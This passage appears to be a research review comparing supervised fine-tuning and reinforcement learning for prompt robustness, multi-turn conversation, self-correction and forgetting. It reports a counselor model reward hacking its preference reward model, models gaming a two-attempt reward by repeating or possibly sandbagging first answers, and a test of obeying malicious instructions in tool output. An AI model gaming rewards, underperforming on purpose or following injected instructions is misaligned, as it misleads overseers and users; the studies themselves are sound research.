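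Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates is still 40% to 57% of performance. Dividing the average gap by the average score over all four models gives matching figures of 56% for single-template training and 40% to 47% for the methods with several templates. Training on varied templates therefore helps, but a model's score on an unfamiliar task still depends heavily on the prompt.

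The size of this gap also depends on the scoring rule. The researchers ran a second test, checking which of the permitted answers each model gave the highest probability. By this measure, the gap for Qwen3-8B after single-template training was 7 points, compared with 34 on Rouge-L. One-at-a-time training raised the worst score by only 1.5 points in Llama-3.2-1B and not at all in Qwen3-0.6B. Much of the small models' large Rouge-L gain therefore probably came from writing answers in the expected form. That still matters to users, and Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L partly because it tests what the model writes. The probability measure may also miss some instability, because a correct option can remain the most probable while its lead shrinks.

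Comparing these models with their base versions is difficult because three of the four could hardly do the tasks before training. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.051, with 0.089 under its best templates and 0.030 under its worst. After SFT on single templates, the gap between best and worst grew from 0.06 to 0.42, but it shrank from 116% to 87% of the average score. SFT therefore made the model more sensitive in absolute terms but less sensitive relative to its average score. The comparison is clearer for Qwen3-8B, because its base version already averaged 0.434. Its gap fell from 0.449 to 0.337 after SFT.

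### Why the added objectives don't carry over

PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, trains on two wordings of a request and penalizes differences between the model's outputs:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{paraphrase}}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)$$

The first two terms are the usual SFT losses. $P$ and $Q$ are the model's output probabilities under the two wordings, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average $M$:

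$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, and the remaining probability goes to a single wrong option, the divergence is about 0.063. It is zero when the probabilities are the same under both wordings.

CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning) adds a term to the training loss that acts on the model's hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside it. This term makes the hidden states more similar for prompts with the same meaning, and less similar for prompts that look alike but mean different things.

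Both methods improved what they directly trained, but the improvement didn't carry over to where it was needed. PPCL's didn't extend to new tasks. On new questions from the training datasets, Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 0.024 after PPCL, compared with 0.109 after single-template SFT. On the unfamiliar test tasks, its divergence was 0.088 after PPCL, the highest of any training method, compared with 0.070 after single-template SFT. Training on several templates with the ordinary loss had also reduced divergence on familiar tasks by a factor of two to five, so PPCL had little left to improve there.

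CoIN's problem was that it taught the models to match different wordings of a prompt mainly when the correct answer was already in the text. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the hidden states were for two wordings of the same example than for different examples. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its objective, its difference was 0.74 to 0.79, while no other method exceeded 0.063. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts writing its answer, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 for the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best ordinary method for both Llama models.

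The researchers did not tune CoIN's settings, so a better version might do more. Another objective worked well on a narrower test. In *Learning from the Undesirable*, Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025) update a copy of the model once to make it worse at the training examples, then penalize differences between the hidden states of the copy and the original. They fine-tuned and tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using five versions of the prompt for the test. The standard deviation across the prompts was 92.1% lower than after ordinary SFT. This shows that an added objective can help with new wordings of a familiar task, though five prompts are too few to measure the reduction precisely.

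### Templates that pull in different directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that templates mixed in a batch interfere with each other. Each template's gradient determines how training on it would change each parameter. If one template would raise a parameter by 3 units and another would lower it by 2, a batch containing both averages the two changes and raises the parameter by only 0.5.

When the two Llama models were trained with all templates in one batch, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters in the 1B model and 64% of the trained parameters in the 8B model. Averaging the gradients canceled 18% to 20% of their size. The conflict was greatest in the first layers, which suggests that it comes from the surface wording.

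The templates agree much more often than chance would predict. If the directions were random, at least two of the five templates would disagree on $1-2/2^5$, or 94%, of parameters.

The conflict also seems to do little harm to robustness. The worst-template score averaged 0.44 over the four models whether training put all templates in one batch or used one at a time, compared with 0.36 for single-template training. The gradient measurements therefore don't give developers a strong reason to prefer one way of mixing templates over another.

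### Changing what the loss counts

In their 2025 study of the instruction-tuning loss, Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\lambda_p\sum_j\log P(p_{ij}\mid p_{i,<j})+\lambda_r\sum_j\log P(r_{ij}\mid p_i,r_{i,<j})\Big]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ are the prompt and response tokens of example $i$, and $N$ is the number of tokens with a nonzero weight. Ordinary SFT has $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. The researchers trained 525 models, one for each of 35 combinations of weights on each of 15 pairs of model and dataset.

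Ordinary SFT had the lowest sensitivity, as measured by POSIX, in only one of the 15 pairs. That is weak evidence against it, since a setting chosen at random from the 35 would have the lowest sensitivity in less than one pair on average. The more informative findings are that lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity and that ordinary SFT often left a model more sensitive than its base version, as it did for Llama-3-8B with all three datasets.

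The second finding does not necessarily contradict Choi's, because the experiments measure different things. POSIX tracks the probability of a whole response and can rise without a loss of accuracy. Chatterjee and colleagues also trained base models on general collections of requests, while Choi trained models on one task with two possible answers. Reducing the response weight makes the model learn less from the example answers, so the researchers recommend a moderate weight as the best compromise between performance and stability.

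### The same model through two interfaces

A fine-tuned model may also depend on parts of the prompt that users never see. Developers can use OpenAI's models through an older interface, Chat Completions, or a newer one, Responses, released on March 11, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI API*). In the blog post *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a model fine-tuned to write ungrammatically made grammatical errors in almost 90% of its answers through Chat Completions but only 10% through Responses.

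The developers suspect that the two interfaces put different hidden markers around the user's text, and that the model learned to write badly only after the older markers. They couldn't check this, and their other fine-tuned models showed smaller differences between the interfaces. One reader saw a difference even in GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning.

Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Inconsistent Fine-Tune Behavior* report a similar problem with GPT-4o models fine-tuned on images. One suggests that OpenAI inserts a system message (instructions placed before the user's) that was missing from the training examples. Another found that the fine-tuning seemed to stop working whenever a prompt included an image, which would be a software fault rather than sensitivity to the prompt. The cause is unknown, but developers should test a fine-tuned model through the interface their users will have, because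 testing through a different one could miss the problem.

### Rewording a task is different from changing it

The findings on SFT conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Choi and Wei and colleagues reworded a task that the model had just been trained on, while Lin and colleagues changed what the model had to write or which rule it had to follow. The frozen-prompt explanation from Lin and colleagues fits both results, since a model that ignores its instruction does well when only the wording changes and badly when the task itself changes.

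Lower sensitivity after SFT may therefore mean that the model relies less on its instruction, rather than that it understands instructions better. Choi's test can't distinguish these possibilities, because every paraphrase required the same decision. Researchers could test this by giving the same models a prompt that reverses the meanings of "Relevant" and "Irrelevant". If the models had learned to ignore the instruction, they would keep using the labels with their original meanings.

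Model size explains part of the remaining disagreement. Before SFT, Qwen3-1.7B's standard deviation was seven times that of Qwen3-8B, so SFT had much more variation to remove. Small models also gained the most from varied templates in Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment. Size can't explain all of it, because Mistral-7B hardly changed and the choice of instruction mattered for Qwen3-8B.

The large gap that remained in Sadrieh and Štefánik's results is also consistent with the other findings, because their test tasks were new to the models. Fine-tuning on one task can make a model less sensitive to that task's wording without teaching it to handle unfamiliar tasks, however they are worded.

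Neither Choi nor Sadrieh and Štefánik trained any model with RL, so their results can't show whether SFT or RL makes models more stable under rewording. The single-template GRPO model that Tang and colleagues tested became more sensitive to new templates, which makes RL look worse than SFT on one instruction. But that was a vision-language model trained on different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

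## Which method holds up when all are trained on conversations?

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of training methods for conversations, because they trained the same four models with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same kind of split mathematics problems. They also tested their own method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA). GRPO averaged higher than SFT and DPO in every model, and RLSTA did better still.

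The conversations come from 800 school mathematics problems. In some, the user adds facts one at a time, and in others, the user corrects wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B wrote all the earlier assistant replies, so each method trained the model only on the last reply. SFT trained it to imitate a correct single-turn reply, DPO paired that reply with the model's own wrong one, and GRPO sampled eight last replies. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the full problem in one message, which left 500 for each Qwen model and 600 for Llama.

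| Average score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.439 | 0.540 | 0.652 | 0.398 |
| SFT | 0.427 | 0.581 | 0.693 | 0.421 |
| DPO | 0.439 | 0.489 | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| GRPO | 0.520 | 0.659 | 0.731 | 0.473 |
| RLSTA | 0.572 | 0.676 | 0.784 | 0.498 |

Each figure averages three tests, which give very different results when averaged over the four models instead:

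| Average over four models | Mathematics, facts added | Mathematics, facts corrected | Code, facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.593 | 0.668 | 0.261 |
| SFT | 0.670 | 0.639 | 0.284 |
| DPO | 0.631 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| GRPO | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.297 |
| RLSTA | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.341 |

SFT helped with added facts, but it lowered scores on corrections in three of the four models, by about 7 points in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and by half a point in Qwen3-4B. DPO lowered scores on corrections in all four models, by 22 points in Llama. The small share of corrections in the Qwen models' training conversations, one fifth, can't explain the decline, because these models improved when trained on the same mixture with GRPO.

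Training on mathematics carried over only slightly to code. More than half of RLSTA's total gain came from one model, Qwen3-4B, which rose from 0.370 to 0.552. The other three gained between 0.04 and 0.07, and GRPO made Qwen2.5-3B slightly worse at code.

GRPO is clearly the better choice for a developer who has these conversations and a program to check the answers. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the SFT loss itself is at fault, because SFT had one target per conversation while GRPO sampled eight replies. Hou and colleagues closed a similar gap in single-turn mathematics by giving SFT as many responses as RL, but this experiment did not include that comparison.

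### Contextual inertia and the single-turn anchor

Chen and colleagues use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to carry its earlier reasoning forward whether or not it still holds. They used GPT-4o to identify the cause of each failed conversation. It attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to an earlier reply that was wrong or misleading, and the rest to a new mistake in the last reply. The share attributed to earlier replies was also above 70% for two stronger OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5-mini.

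The choice of conversations favors this result. The researchers used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time in one message, so new mistakes were bound to be fairly rare. A second measurement, which doesn't rely on GPT-4o's judgment, supports the same explanation. With one try per problem, scores dropped by more than 20% when facts arrived gradually and by 10% when the user corrected facts. When a problem counted as solved if any of eight tries succeeded, the drops were under 7% and about 2%. The models could usually still solve the problem, but the conversation made them less likely to do so.

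RLSTA uses the model's single-turn behavior as a guide. It takes the last reply $m$ from a conversation and asks how probable the original model would find that reply if it had received all the correct facts, $i^{\mathrm{full}}$, in one message:

$$R_s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_t\mid i^{\mathrm{full}},m_{<t})\Big)^{1/L}\qquad\qquad R=R_v+\tfrac18R_s$$

Here $L$ is the reply's length in tokens, and $R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an $R_s$ of 0.71. If the last probability were 0.01, $R_s$ would be 0.19. In the physical therapy example, a sentence about insurance covering 80% of the bill would lower $R_s$, because there is nothing about insurance in the full problem.

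The weight of one eighth keeps correctness the main factor, so in a group of eight replies with at least one wrong answer, every correct reply still has a positive advantage. The anchor matters most when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but in RLSTA the replies still differ in $R_s$, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even small differences up to advantages of the usual size.

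After training, the models' last replies still resembled the previous reply when the earlier conversation was good, but less so when it was bad. Single-turn mathematics scores changed by −0.9% to +3.3%. The models also improved on two patterns that were not in the training data, both of which mix new facts with corrections. When the user gave a full set of wrong facts and then corrected them all, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.574 to 0.858.

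The anchor adds little to GRPO for corrections, although the RLSTA paper presents corrections as a main reason to use it. On corrections, RLSTA leads GRPO by less than a point on average, and it trails GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. Its advantage over GRPO comes from its results on added facts and code. Training on the anchor alone, with no reward for correct answers, worked about as well as the full method, but the training conversations had already been selected with an answer checker. Without that selection, the anchor alone did about as well as GRPO on the same data, so it is still useful for tasks that no program can check.

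RLSTA can only bring a model up to its single-turn ability, so it can't help with problems the model fails even when it has all the facts. It also relies on the user to eventually provide those facts, and it doesn't teach the model to ask for them.

### How small errors compound

Imitation has another weakness over many turns. A model trained on a teacher's conversations learns only from situations that the teacher's replies led to. In use, the model's own replies shape the conversation, and one mistake can lead to a situation the training data didn't cover.

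In the worst case, the error from imitating a teacher grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each turn while it follows the teacher, and gets every turn wrong after its first mistake. It will average 0.53 wrong turns in a 10-turn task and 1.97 in a 20-turn task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

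DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm from robotics and control, reduces this growth to a straight line. The student model takes some of the turns, and the teacher supplies the reply it would have given in each situation that comes up. The student then trains on those replies with the ordinary SFT loss. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied this to models that fix software bugs over dozens of turns. They tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects:

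| Bugs fixed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student completes the whole task itself while the teacher's token probabilities guide its training. DAgger's lead over SFT is the useful comparison because the two methods share a loss and a teacher and differ mainly in who created the situations. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the 4B student's token probabilities and the teacher's during the student's own runs. With SFT, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

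GRPO's poor result here doesn't show that RL is bad at long tasks. GRPO trained on 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and had no teacher. It also started from models that rarely succeeded, so most groups of attempts would have given it little to learn from.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version. The student starts the task, a stronger model takes over at a random turn, and the student trains only on the stronger model's part of runs that fixed the bug. This improved results over plain imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion one. But training the student on its own complete runs could make it much worse, even when every run had succeeded, partly because some runs contained long stretches of repeated actions. So it helps to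 have the student create the situations, but not necessarily to have it imitate everything it did in them.

Compounding errors can't explain why GRPO beat SFT in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because both methods trained on the same earlier replies. It also hardly mattered which model wrote those replies. With RLSTA, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.572 using its own conversations and 0.553 using Llama's, and the difference for Llama was even smaller. However, these conversations lasted only a few turns, while a bug fix can take 80 turns.

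### Learning to correct one's own mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that imitation can teach a model to fix other models' mistakes but not its own. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a now-obsolete Google model, two attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did.

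| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 |
| RL on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |

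The untrained model spoiled far more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. SFT on successful corrections made this slightly worse, since the answer changed in every training example. Adding examples in which a right answer was kept solved that problem, but the model trained on the larger set of pairs never corrected anything. The model trained on ordinary pairs fixed 27 answers and spoiled 18, a difference that could easily be chance. SCoRe, the paper's RL method, fixed 29 and spoiled only 7.

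During training, the SFT model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own. A coding experiment showed the same pattern. SFT and SCoRe were almost equally good at repairing another model's programs, scoring 59.8% and 60.6%. When they revised their own programs, SFT's score fell by 1.8 points and SCoRe's rose by 12.2. The two coding tests used different problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

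RL alone didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers rewarded the second attempt in the ordinary way, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. This gets as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. SCoRe discourages it by training in two stages. Stage one trains the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model. Stage two trains both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ score the first and second attempts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

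With this bonus, a model could earn more by failing on purpose the first time. If $\alpha$ is 2, a model that is right both times earns 2 in total, while one that is wrong first and then right earns 3. There is little sign that this happened, since SCoRe's first attempts were much better than the untrained model's, though slightly worse than those of the model trained on single attempts.

Later work confirms that models trained with ordinary RL over two turns tend to stop changing their answers. *PAG* (2025) found this in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, and its version of SCoRe only partly prevented it. PAG's own method, which has the model check its first answer and revise only if it finds a mistake, worked better. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that starting with preference training on individual reasoning steps gave more reliable self-correction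 than starting with SFT. SCoRe is still a common baseline, for example in *DRIFT* (2026) and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026).

RL also has to build on some ability the model already has. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct themselves in Korean when trained with GRPO.

### Rewards for waiting and for asking

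If early guesses cause the problem, training could reward the model for waiting to answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAAR, a method that trains the model on whole conversations it generates itself. In 10% of them, the user never supplies all the facts, and the method rewards the model for writing "Abstain". In the rest, it rewards a correct final answer. Training starts with complete problems in a single message, then moves to problems split into two pieces and adds more pieces as the model improves.

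| Qwen3-8B, average of four tasks | All pieces in one message | Sharded | Multi-turn ratio | Correctly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 50.6 | 62.6% | 33.5% |
| SFT on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 75.9 | 47.9 | 62.7% | 49.0% |
| RLAAR | 81.4 | 60.6 | 75.1% | 73.4% |

Both scores in the ratio fell after SFT, so the ratio doesn't show the harm. RLAAR raised the sharded score by 10 points without lowering the other score. The SFT model was trained to imitate a different model's responses, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

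RL that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen3-1.7B's ratio from 58.8% to 64.3%, and adding the abstention reward raised it to 71.9%. When half of the training conversations called for abstaining, however, the model abstained correctly 93% of the time, but its ratio fell to 27.4% because it also refused questions it could have answered.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for what it leads to later in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward combines task success with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question scores well if the user's answer leads to a better result, but it gets no reward just for being asked.

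The researchers used this reward with several training methods. For SFT, they built conversations from the highest-scoring replies, and for DPO, they paired high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones. They then trained the SFT model further with PPO, and the DPO model further with online DPO on newly generated conversations.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Mathematics |
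|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| PPO after SFT | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Online DPO after DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

BLEU measures how much wording the finished document shares with the simulated user's target article. SFT barely beat prompting. The models trained on newly generated conversations usually did best, but they also had more training. On the mathematics test, which has only 200 problems, SFT and PPO differ by a single problem.

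CollabLLM has better evidence of usefulness than most of these methods because 201 people wrote documents with either it or one of two baselines without its training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and users spent 10.4% less time. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

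Neither approach suits corrections, because a request that looks complete gives the model no reason to abstain or ask. CollabLLM also depends on a user who answers questions. When Chen and colleagues tested it on sharded problems, it scored 0.433 in mathematics, slightly below the original model's 0.443, while RLSTA scored 0.654. RLAAR did much better on this kind of test. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLAAR's average ratio was 0.764 and RLSTA's was 0.744, but RLSTA's rose to 0.773 when the model was told it could abstain.

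Training a model to wait doesn't require examples from a stronger model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec rebuilt the SFT data for Llama-3.1-8B using only the model's own replies, and concluded that the outside model in their original setup had been convenient but was not the source of what Llama learned.

### Holding to a system prompt

A model should sometimes resist later user messages that conflict with its system prompt, which is the developer's instructions for the whole conversation, such as a rule to discuss only sales emails. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 system prompts from real applications, wrote user messages that fit or conflicted with them, and trained several models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

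Better SFT examples gave modest improvements over generic ones, and adding DPO gave large improvements on some tests. The DPO data had three parts of about equal size. In one, the preferred responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from a weaker model that broke the rules more often. In the other two, the rejected responses followed a different system prompt or a looser version of the request. DPO succeeded here but failed on corrected facts. One likely reason is that the pairs here differ in the behavior the developers wanted to change. DPO also added training data, so the results don't show how much the model would have improved with additional SFT on good examples instead. The study includes no RL run.

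In a test where text from a software tool contained malicious instructions, Llama-3.1-8B followed them 4.2% of the time before training, 0.9% after SFT and never after DPO. It completed the user's real task 25% of the time before training, 32% after SFT and 28% after DPO, but the difference between SFT and DPO on this measure is too small to tell which did better.

Long conversations remained difficult even for the best of these models. The researchers filled the context with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. Adding more examples made the model more likely to stop following the prompt when the examples were spread over separate turns, but not when they were all in one message.

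### When the model learns to please the scorer

RL's advantage over SFT in these experiments depends mostly on rewards that a program can check. For counseling or creative writing, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which the trained model can learn to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model as a clinical counselor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward model gave the counselor rising scores throughout training, but the counselor's score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay".

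Training on whole conversations might have prevented this, since a reward model that sees the earlier replies could detect the repetition. The researchers therefore had the counselor model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged the scores. MindEval scores again rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing, and the model showed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once.

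They also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that contrasted good replies with ones showing these habits. The counselor then exploited the retrained model with mostly different habits. Having another language model look for new habits every five training steps and subtract points for them worked better. This kept MindEval scores in whole conversations high throughout training, though the method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared.

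## Why the methods differ

SFT and RL differ in several ways at once, and researchers disagree about which differences explain the results. Earlier sections covered varied prompts, matched data, low entropy and compounding errors as possible explanations. Other proposed explanations are that RL keeps a model closer to its starting point, optimizes KL divergence in the opposite direction from SFT, trains on fresh samples and learns from wrong answers. Most tests of these ideas measure forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. Few involve reworded prompts, and none of the main experiments below uses multi-turn conversations.

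### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a model forgets more the further it moves from the original model, and that RL forgets less because it finds solutions nearby. They measure the distance on prompts from the new task:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. When a task has many right answers, two models can solve it equally well at very different distances. In ParityMNIST, a toy task from the paper, a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. These are invented probabilities for one such picture:

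| | Answer 0 | Each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Each odd digit | Correct | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% | 0 |
| Model A | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 99% | 2.09 |

Model A's distance is $0.8\log\frac{0.16}{0.198}+0.2\log\frac{0.04}{0.002}$, or 0.43. Model B's is almost five times as large because it also no longer gives four correct answers that the original model gave. RL tends toward Model A because it rewards every even digit. SFT leads to Model B when every even digit is labeled "0", as in one of the SFT runs by Shenfeld and colleagues.

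The paper also proves a version of this. If you sample from a model $\pi$ and discard the wrong answers, the remaining distribution $q$ is the fully correct one closest to $\pi$, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeats that step, and under certain assumptions it ends at the correct policy nearest to the original model. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those assumptions, so the proof supports expecting this as a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

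In the toy experiment, the network first learned to recognize both digits and items of clothing, then trained only on digits. A single curve based on distance fitted both RL and SFT, and explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the parameter change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the best test of the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the original network's and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This SFT model forgot less than the RL model, so RL's advantage on this task came from the distribution it reached rather than from the algorithm.

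The results for language models are less clear-cut. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. RL left scores on six other benchmarks nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. SFT lowered them, and models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on the science questions. Distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The six benchmarks included IFEval, which tests instruction following, but the study did not reword any prompts.

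Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who developed RLSTA, found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown (a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target), then measured the average drop in performance on tasks outside the training. For SFT, they used either the original model's own correct answers or those of Llama-3.3-70B.

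| Distance, then drop in points | SFT on own answers | SFT on larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
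| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

GRPO always stayed closest to the starting model and forgot least. But in four of the six rows, the SFT model that moved further forgot less. The overall correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.52, which is hard to interpret because it pools tasks whose distances differ by a factor of hundreds.

Two smaller studies also found cases where the distance a model moved did not predict how much it forgot. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT model even though its outputs had moved further in KL divergence. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which used a different measure of distance, an SFT model and an on-policy distillation model moved almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092) but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.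 An RL model at a similar distance lost almost nothing, but it had also learned little, improving from 44.8% to 47.2% on school mathematics.

Distance therefore predicts the broad difference between RL and SFT fairly well. It doesn't reliably predict which of two SFT models will forget more, so it is probably not the only cause.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and SFT and RL put them in opposite orders. This is a separate matter from the distance above, because it compares the model with the target of its training and not with the model it started from. Let $\pi^*$ be that target. Lambert derives both relationships:

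$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi^*)\qquad\qquad J_{\mathrm{RL}}=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

In SFT, $\pi^*$ is the distribution that produced the examples and $H$ is its entropy. In RL, $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Neither $H(\pi^*)$ nor $\log Z$ depends on the model in training, so SFT minimizes the forward KL, which averages over responses from $\pi^*$, while RL minimizes the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own responses.

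The two directions penalize different mistakes. Suppose the target splits its probability between two good answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread-out model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model because it heavily penalizes missing a good answer. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model because it heavily penalizes giving a bad answer and only lightly penalizes ignoring answer B. Researchers call these behaviors mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. In experiments, RL preserves old abilities better than SFT, even though mode-covering SFT should keep them and mode-seeking RL might abandon them for one well-rewarded behavior.

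Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which each response is a single number. The target has an "old" peak near −3, which represents what the model already knows, and a "new" peak at 3.5, which represents the new task. A model that is a single bell curve on the old peak has to leave it to learn the task. By the time the model covers the new peak well, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore preserves slightly more of the old peak, as one would expect.

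In the next setup, the model had two bell curves, one roughly on the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5, between the two peaks. With reverse KL, the training samples come from both curves. Samples from the old curve already fit the target, so they move that curve little, while samples from the smaller curve move it toward the new peak. With forward KL, all the examples come from the new task, so the model can lower its loss by taking probability away from the old curve. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak, and reverse KL lost almost none.

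The prediction fails because it assumes that a model has a single peak, which can only be in one place. Training can change how a language model responds to one kind of request without changing its other responses. But training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was further from the model's second curve.

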